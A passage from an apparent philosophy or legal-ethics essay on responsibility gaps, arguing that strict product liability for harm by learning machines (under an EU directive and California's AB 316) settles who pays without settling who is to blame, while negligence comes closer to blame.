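Matthias could accept all of this, because he asked society to find another way of dealing with harm by learning machines, and making the manufacturer pay is one. A philosopher who believes in responsibility gaps can say that both legislatures have decided who pays without deciding who is to blame. The toy company in the middle row pays although it deserves no blame. It can even insure itself against having to pay, which nobody can do against deserving blame. The privacy committee asked what recourse injured people would have. Their need for recourse is a good reason to make someone pay, but it is not evidence that anyone did wrong.

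This objection is correct about strict liability. If an EU court awards the girl's parents compensation, that does not mean the court found that somebody treated their daughter carelessly.

The objection is much less convincing for negligence, and so for many of the cases in which AB 316 will matter. Finding XYZ negligent is close to what people ordinarily mean by blaming someone for an accident, though the law judges people by what a reasonable person would have done, not by what they themselves could manage. A learner driver who does her best may therefore be negligent and deserve very little blame, but a company that skips safety tests to save money does not have that excuse.

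Strict liability doesn't prevent anyone from asking about blame, either. Once the company has paid, the parents can still ask whether its engineers ever considered a speed limit, and they may find the answer in the documents the company had to disclose. But this helps only if there is a lawsuit, and companies often settle early, as Uber did in Tempe. The family may then get the money without much of an explanation.

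If the dog goes wrong in a way nobody could have discovered, nobody is to blame, and under the directive the company may not have to pay. The victim will still have a hospital bill for the wrist. For victims who can't get compensation from anyone, Article 8(5) allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money. Such a scheme could pay the bill without falsely blaming anyone.
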